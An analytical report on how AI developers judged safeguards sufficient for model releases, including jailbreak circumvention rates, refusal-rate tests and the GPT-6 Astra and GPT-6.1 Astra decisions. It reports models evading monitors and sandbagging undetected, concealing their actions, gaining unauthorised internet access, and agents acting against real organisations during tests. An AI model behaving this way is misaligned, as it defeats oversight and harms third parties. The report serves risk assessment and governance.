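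Two papers from December 2025 extend this approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into separate quantities and asks the same experts to estimate each one for models at several capability levels. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, under a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattack scenarios. It starts with the risk without AI, separately estimates how AI changes the effectiveness, volume and targets of attacks, and combines the estimates by repeated random sampling. It also compares the human experts' estimates with estimates produced by language models.

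The three-part formula holds the number of attempts fixed, and estimating that number separately from the attempts' effectiveness corrects this weakness. For cybercrime, the change in the number of attempts may be the larger effect, since an AI model can help one gang attack many more companies. The experts' ranges are still narrower than the real uncertainty, because they cover only doubts about quantities in the risk model, not the chance that the researchers missed a type of attack.

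There seems to be no published equivalent for biological attacks. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which did not break an attack down into steps. Laboratory studies test one part of the process. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. How much this raises the chance of a successful attack is still a matter of judgment.

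An attacker who gets past the safeguards may also gain less than the full uplift, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. Guessing would score 25% because the questions have four options, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first jailbreak and about 15% with the second. If uplift fell in the same proportion, the added risk in the invented example would drop from 0.045 points to about 0.022 or 0.007. But AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as an unprotected model's, so a cautious developer would assume no loss of uplift.

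### Which inputs rest on measurement

| Input | Value in the example | What a developer can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | Very little; past attacks and intelligence give some indication | How many people will try, and whether the model attracts more |
| Circumvention rate | 5% | The time, money and number of tries that testers need | How real attackers compare with testers, and what new methods will appear |
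| Uplift per successful circumvention | 0.018 points | Test scores, and novices' performance on harmless laboratory tasks | How much better performance raises the chance of a real attack succeeding |

The guesses can easily affect the estimate more than the measurements do. Suppose the developer can say only that 15 to 150 attempts occur a year, that 1% to 20% of them get past the safeguards, and that the uplift is 0.006 to 0.054 points. The added risk is then between 0.0009 and 1.62 points a year. The low figure is less than half of a developer's share of 0.002 points, and the high one is about 800 times that share.

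If better testing established the circumvention rate as exactly 5%, the highest estimate would still be 90 times the lowest. A company can therefore spend heavily on red-teaming and still not know whether it meets an absolute target. Google acknowledges in its framework that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If the model doesn't attract new attackers, a standard that compares risk with the baseline doesn't require the company to guess how many attempts there will be, but the company still has to guess how much uplift the model provides.

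### Whether a refusal rate can stand in for risk

Given these difficulties, a company may prefer to report how often its model refuses harmful requests or, like xAI, to limit how often it answers them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. If that share equalled the circumvention rate, the added risk from a model of the same capability would have fallen by about four fifths.

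There are good reasons to doubt that it does. OpenAI backs up refusals with classifiers and later detection, so the true circumvention rate may be much lower than 8.5%. It may also be higher, because attackers don't stop after one refusal. In tests by Cisco, which sells security products, single messages got past Claude Opus 4.5 2.19% of the time and GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time. Over several messages, which is a more realistic test, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%, so two models that had looked almost equally safe differed by more than a factor of two. But the requests included profanity and hate speech, so these rates don't apply directly to weapons.

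The risk estimate also depends on the choice of test questions. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks that testers found earlier and against new automated attacks. A high refusal rate on the old jailbreaks shows that the company has fixed known problems, but an attacker will look for unknown ones.

AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the information may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A refusal rate also gives equal weight to every answer, though one accurate answer to the hardest question in a project could matter more than a hundred answers to easy ones.

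A refusal rate is best used to compare versions of a model on the same fixed set of attacks, where a sudden drop would be a clear warning. To use it as a limit on risk, a company would need evidence of how the rate relates to how often persistent attackers succeed. It would also need new evidence for each model, because each harmful answer from a more capable model can do more harm.

### When the danger comes from the model's own conduct

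If a model might cause harm without anyone asking it to, the estimate uses the amount of work the model does instead of the number of attempts, and how often it does something harmful that nobody stops instead of the circumvention rate. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. If the model produced 100 million completions, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 incidents. Few, if any, might be serious, and Anthropic found that the attempts it observed were aimed at finishing the user's task.

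Such rates depend heavily on the setting. When AISI tested five models on hacking exercises, the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder. These rates are roughly a thousand times Anthropic's figure, although a run contains many completions and the exercises gave the models more opportunity and reason to cheat. Nobody has observed catastrophic behaviour often enough to measure its rate, and neither figure is an estimate of it.

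Tests for misconduct are also less informative if the model can recognise them. According to AISI, models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and can deliberately underperform when instructed to. By December 2025, AISI had not seen a model deliberately underperform on its own initiative during its tests. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well whenever it did, only about 135 of 1,350 clean trials would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its rate of misconduct would then be 2.2% instead of 0.22%. If it recognised every test, clean trials could not lower that limit, however many were run.

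Copies of a model also share its faults. Fifty human attackers differ in skill and patience, but a million copies of one model may all respond to an unusual situation in the same way. If the developer's tests leave out that situation, repeating them will not reveal the fault.

The tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations.

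A company can avoid the problem of recognition by testing its safeguards instead of the model's intentions. Testers can act as a model that is trying to cause harm and see how often the company's monitors catch them. AISI has begun to test the internal monitors of AI companies in this way. This again produces a measurable rate, and the 3/*n* rule again limits what the company can claim if the monitors catch every attempt. To estimate the risk, the company would still have to guess how often a model would try to cause harm, and whether it would try anything the testers had not thought of.

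## How developers have judged safeguards sufficient in actual releases

Because residual risk is hard to estimate, a company's release decisions are often better evidence of the standard it applies than the wording of its policy. Developers have released several models that had or may have crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI has withheld at least one model.

### Precautionary decisions in 2025

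Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers aimed at weapons questions and stronger protection of the model's weights.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the policy then in force had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model met the ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard called for threat modelling, several layers of defence, red-teaming, quick repair of weaknesses, monitoring and rules for trusted users. The institute describes these requirements as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. A company can meet such a standard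 by installing the controls and satisfying two executives that they work, without estimating how much the controls reduce the risk.

Anthropic also relaxed the security standard in an amendment that took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out. The company called the change minor, and it concerned theft by sophisticated insiders rather than misuse by customers.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, it had announced that its models were approaching this threshold and described how it would strengthen safeguards and testing.

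It makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive when a mistake could be catastrophic. But a company that doesn't know how dangerous its model would be without safeguards can't calculate how much of the added risk the safeguards must remove.

Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on the model's limited capabilities instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model did not reach the first critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. It did reach an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google didn't have to judge whether safeguards reduced the risk enough, because its policy treats the risk below a critical level as acceptable. Whether the decision was sound therefore depends on how accurately the tests measured capability and whether Google set the critical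 level low enough.

### What "very low" risk means

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it wrote that this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". For a model over the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

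Anthropic had tried out this kind of report in 2025 on Claude Opus 4. The company rated the risk that sabotage by the model would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating but disputed parts of the argument.

Such agreement is less informative than it sounds, because "very low" has no fixed numerical meaning. Two reviewers could both endorse the rating when one means a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in a million. Only the second figure would be within the invented developer's share of 1 in 50,000. If Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low", readers would know that it thought the risk had risen, but not by how much.

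A reviewer can still test the argument behind a rating given in words, for instance by asking whether the company's monitoring would catch the sabotage it describes. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, which makes it harder to pick sympathetic ones.

Anthropic made a stronger claim outside these reports in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Anthropic, too, had disclosed incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations during tests. Both can be true if the safeguards were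 absent or weaker in those tests, but the incidents are a reason to ask for evidence before accepting Anthropic's claim.

### Four weeks from "cannot rule out" to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, its highest threshold. The company published its main decisions as it made them.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out critical cyber capabilities, and pauses work on Astra that lacks its new security controls |
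| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

OpenAI's framework lacks a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI published one in a blog post only two days before the release. Under that standard, the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on such targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions by the model that could cause significant harm.

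This is more specific than "sufficiently minimize", because it identifies the attackers, what they must be unable to do, and the targets. Taken literally, the misuse requirement comes close to requiring a return to baseline risk, since safeguards that fully prevented these attacks would leave no added risk from them. But OpenAI doesn't say how often a safeguard may fail and still count as robust, or how fast a response must be to count as rapid.

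It is less clear whether OpenAI halted development until it had specified that standard, as its framework requires. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the activities that did not meet its stricter controls. Some training and testing of Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would, as the framework required, "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, which is a milder step than halting it.

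On 7 August, OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be Critical, and it could cite this in its defence. It could also argue that the controls it introduced that day were the specified safeguards, and its leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure. But its Frontier Governance Framework treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out. By that rule, the halt should have applied from 7 August. Whether the company complied remains unclear, because the public record doesn't show whether it had an internal Critical standard at that point.

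### The evidence that Astra's safeguards would work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes the company's internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The summary names three catastrophes that the safeguards are meant to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The summary doesn't estimate the probability of any of them, with or without safeguards. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, so it may have internal estimates for these catastrophes.

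OpenAI's evidence on misuse comes mainly from attempts to break the safeguards:

- It retried jailbreaks that people had already reported and systematic variations on them. None produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Its own searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that obtained help with developing attacks. It introduced fixes and continued testing them.
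- Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that both got past the rules and left the model capable enough to be useful. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't.

This is better evidence than a list of installed controls. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, so real attackers would probably find the same weaknesses more slowly. But the evidence doesn't put an upper limit on the circumvention rate. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. That figure can't be used in the 3/*n* rule, which requires a number of independent attempts.

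Most of OpenAI's other results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Such comparisons can be misleading when the new model is more capable. The share of cyber jailbreaks that succeeded fell almost fivefold. Even if the circumvention rate had fallen as much, Astra would leave less residual risk than Sol only if Astra without safeguards added less than about five times as much risk as Sol without safeguards.

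Irregular, an AI security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges and Sol solved 34, a ratio of about 2.5. When OpenAI tested whether the models could break through software barriers like those it uses internally, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. Neither ratio measures risk, and the hardest tasks may matter most. In supervised tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra took control of a fully updated, well-protected browser after 41 hours of work in total, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results and chose the stricter classification.

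For biology, where Astra is rated High, OpenAI describes a more modest goal. It worries less about a single dangerous answer because it expects an attacker would need repeated help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocked answers and account bans to create "meaningful friction". This standard is based on delay, like the one Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that OpenAI doesn't say how much delay is enough.

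SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested the safeguarded model externally. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, so the share it wrongly answered fell by about half. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The 17% it wrongly answered isn't a circumvention rate, but it would be hard to claim from this result that risk had returned to its earlier level.

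### A known weakness that did not stop the release

OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra might cause harm without being asked. Astra did well on tests of this. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a decoy system within reach, to see whether they would break into it instead of doing the work. Sol tried to break into the decoy in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct.

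OpenAI's monitoring tests were much less reassuring. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading only that reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI had limited time and didn't test whether the model would do so.

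This weakness affects capability tests as well as the monitors. OpenAI uses these tests to place Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. If the model deliberately did badly on those tests, OpenAI might choose safeguards that were too weak.

OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that these failures occurred mainly when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that other tests suggested Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions performed better and caught every attack on the decoy system. But in the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test recognition 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

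Monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. The monitor runs while the model acts instead of approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI disclosed these limits and still judged the safeguards sufficient overall, so its standard evidently allows serious weaknesses in one safeguard if others might compensate.

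### How limited access affected the decision

OpenAI released Astra with two levels of access to its cyber capabilities. Ordinary users got a version that refuses most advanced requests. The company initially gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities. Semafor noted that Anthropic had similarly restricted the release of its Mythos model.

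In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a sample attack that proves a software flaw is real, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, which security teams use to find weaknesses, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even the Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced requests.

In terms of the three-part formula, restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can use the more permissive version without a jailbreak. It also makes the residual risk depend more on how well OpenAI chooses its trusted users and protects their accounts. Criminals who stole one of those accounts would have the same access as its owner. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

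OpenAI therefore counted limited access among the safeguards that it judged sufficient together. It doesn't say whether it would have reached the same conclusion if everyone could use the Daybreak Blue version, and it gives no rule for how many organisations it may admit before it has to reassess the risk. It intends to expand the programme, and even if each new member is trustworthy, more accounts raise the chance that someone steals or misuses at least one.

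According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair weaknesses. Those repairs would reduce the risk of attack, so tighter restrictions don't always lower the total risk.

### Two smaller models and an unknown pass mark

Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI seems to have relied more on already established controls in this decision than in its decision on Astra.

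All three models took the same jailbreak tests, with their other safeguards switched off. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused.

| Model | Threshold reached in biology | Severe biological requests refused | Threshold reached in cybersecurity | Cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 98.2% | Critical | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | 81.3% | High | 79.8% |
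| GPT-6 Luna | High | 73.0% | High | 87.5% |

OpenAI doesn't publish a pass mark for this test, but it released Luna and Astra at the same threshold even though Luna failed to refuse 27% of the severe biological attacks, fifteen times Astra's 1.8%. Either the pass mark is 73% or lower, or the test alone doesn't determine whether a model may be released. The second is more likely because classifiers provide a separate layer of protection. Astra's 98.2% refusal rate may be a better guide to what OpenAI can achieve than to what it requires.

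### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model also sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI shelved the release even though the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

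OpenAI evidently measured these faults, since it could compare their frequency with the previous model's. But neither account gives the level GPT-6.1 Astra needed to reach or how far it fell short. OpenAI already publishes results for similar behaviour, such as how often a model tries to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer. It could publish a maximum acceptable rate for such behaviour without helping attackers.

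The comparison with the predecessor suggests an unwritten rule that a new model should not behave worse than the last one. If there is such a rule, it doesn't cover every safety measure, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor for misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was a decline in honesty and respect for limits that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, because GPT-6.1 Astra actually misbehaved in tests, whereas the monitoring tests mostly showed what GPT-6 Astra could hide when told to. But if a model is hard to monitor, its apparent good behaviour is also weaker evidence that it is safe.

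It's also unclear whether the standard is fixed. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must have raised its standard since it released Sol. That might be justified, because the same misconduct can do more harm in a more capable model. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters in August that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as eWeek reported. Stricter requirements for more dangerous models could keep residual risk constant, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how much residual risk OpenAI intends to allow.

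The decision is still important evidence that OpenAI's standard is more than a formality. The company gave up a planned launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it lost time but not most of its investment.

### OpenAI's review at each stage

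In a post of 18 November, OpenAI described safety as a series of judgments that begins long before release, and divided a model's life into three stages. During research, the company relies on isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to prevent misuse by customers.

The evidence that safeguards are sufficient depends on what the model can access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure, models in training can no longer access the live internet, but employees may later connect a model to the internet and to OpenAI's code and internal messages. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. A separate control lets staff stop a research model from producing further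 output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

An incident at OpenAI tested these judgments. In August, the company described new network controls designed to prevent a single breach from giving a model unauthorised internet access. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place. On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

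The incident shows that OpenAI had overestimated isolation, an important safeguard, within weeks of strengthening it. The August decision may still have been reasonable, since isolation was only one of several layers and OpenAI did stop the training. A safety margin is meant to cover this kind of overestimate, but OpenAI hasn't stated how large its margin is. The figures it has published, such as 35 seconds and 11 days, measure how fast it can respond and how long it stopped the training.

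### What the decisions have in common

| Model | Finding about its capabilities | Main basis for the decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | ASL-3 controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Below the critical levels | Limited capability | Google |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Safeguards for High models | OpenAI's leadership |
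| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Probably below the AI research threshold | Judgment of capability, with a sabotage report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Tests of several safeguards, and limited access | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High in both | The same safeguards as their predecessors | OpenAI |
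| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld September 2026 | No threshold cited | Conduct below an unpublished bar | OpenAI |

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the most fully explained of these. The company judged its safeguards sufficient, and supported this mostly by comparing Astra's behaviour and robustness with those of an earlier model. It didn't claim that risk had returned to its earlier level. To support that claim, it would have needed to compare the risk of a successful attack with and without Astra, and to count the benefit to defenders, which might be large.

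The decisions also differ in what could have changed them. A higher test score could have put Gemini 2.5 Pro over a critical level, and a missing control could have delayed Claude Opus 4. OpenAI would presumably have delayed Astra to fix a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request and preserved the model's full capability. OpenAI's public reasoning doesn't specify how much residual risk would have stopped the release.

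In every case the developer decided whether to release its own model. Outsiders supplied some of the evidence, but SecureBio, Irregular and AISI reported on particular abilities or safeguards and were not asked to approve the release. AISI said it was making no claim about how well Astra could be monitored overall. An outside group's participation in testing therefore doesn't show that it agreed with the developer's decision.

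### Attempts to let outsiders check the verdicts

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Their first assessments concern training and internal use, so they won't directly determine whether the safeguards on a public release are sufficient.

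Apollo's task comes closest to testing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that the company could detect any reasoning behind such an attempt. The monitoring tests on Astra cast the most doubt on the claim about detection.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

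Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. Such an order would give people outside the company a say in each release, but they would still need a standard to apply. If they used OpenAI's, they would have to decide for themselves what "sufficient" means.

OpenAI has since proposed a common industry standard. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor how the model works, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. This criterion is more concrete than "sufficient"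 and concerns the weakness that OpenAI accepted when it released Astra. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
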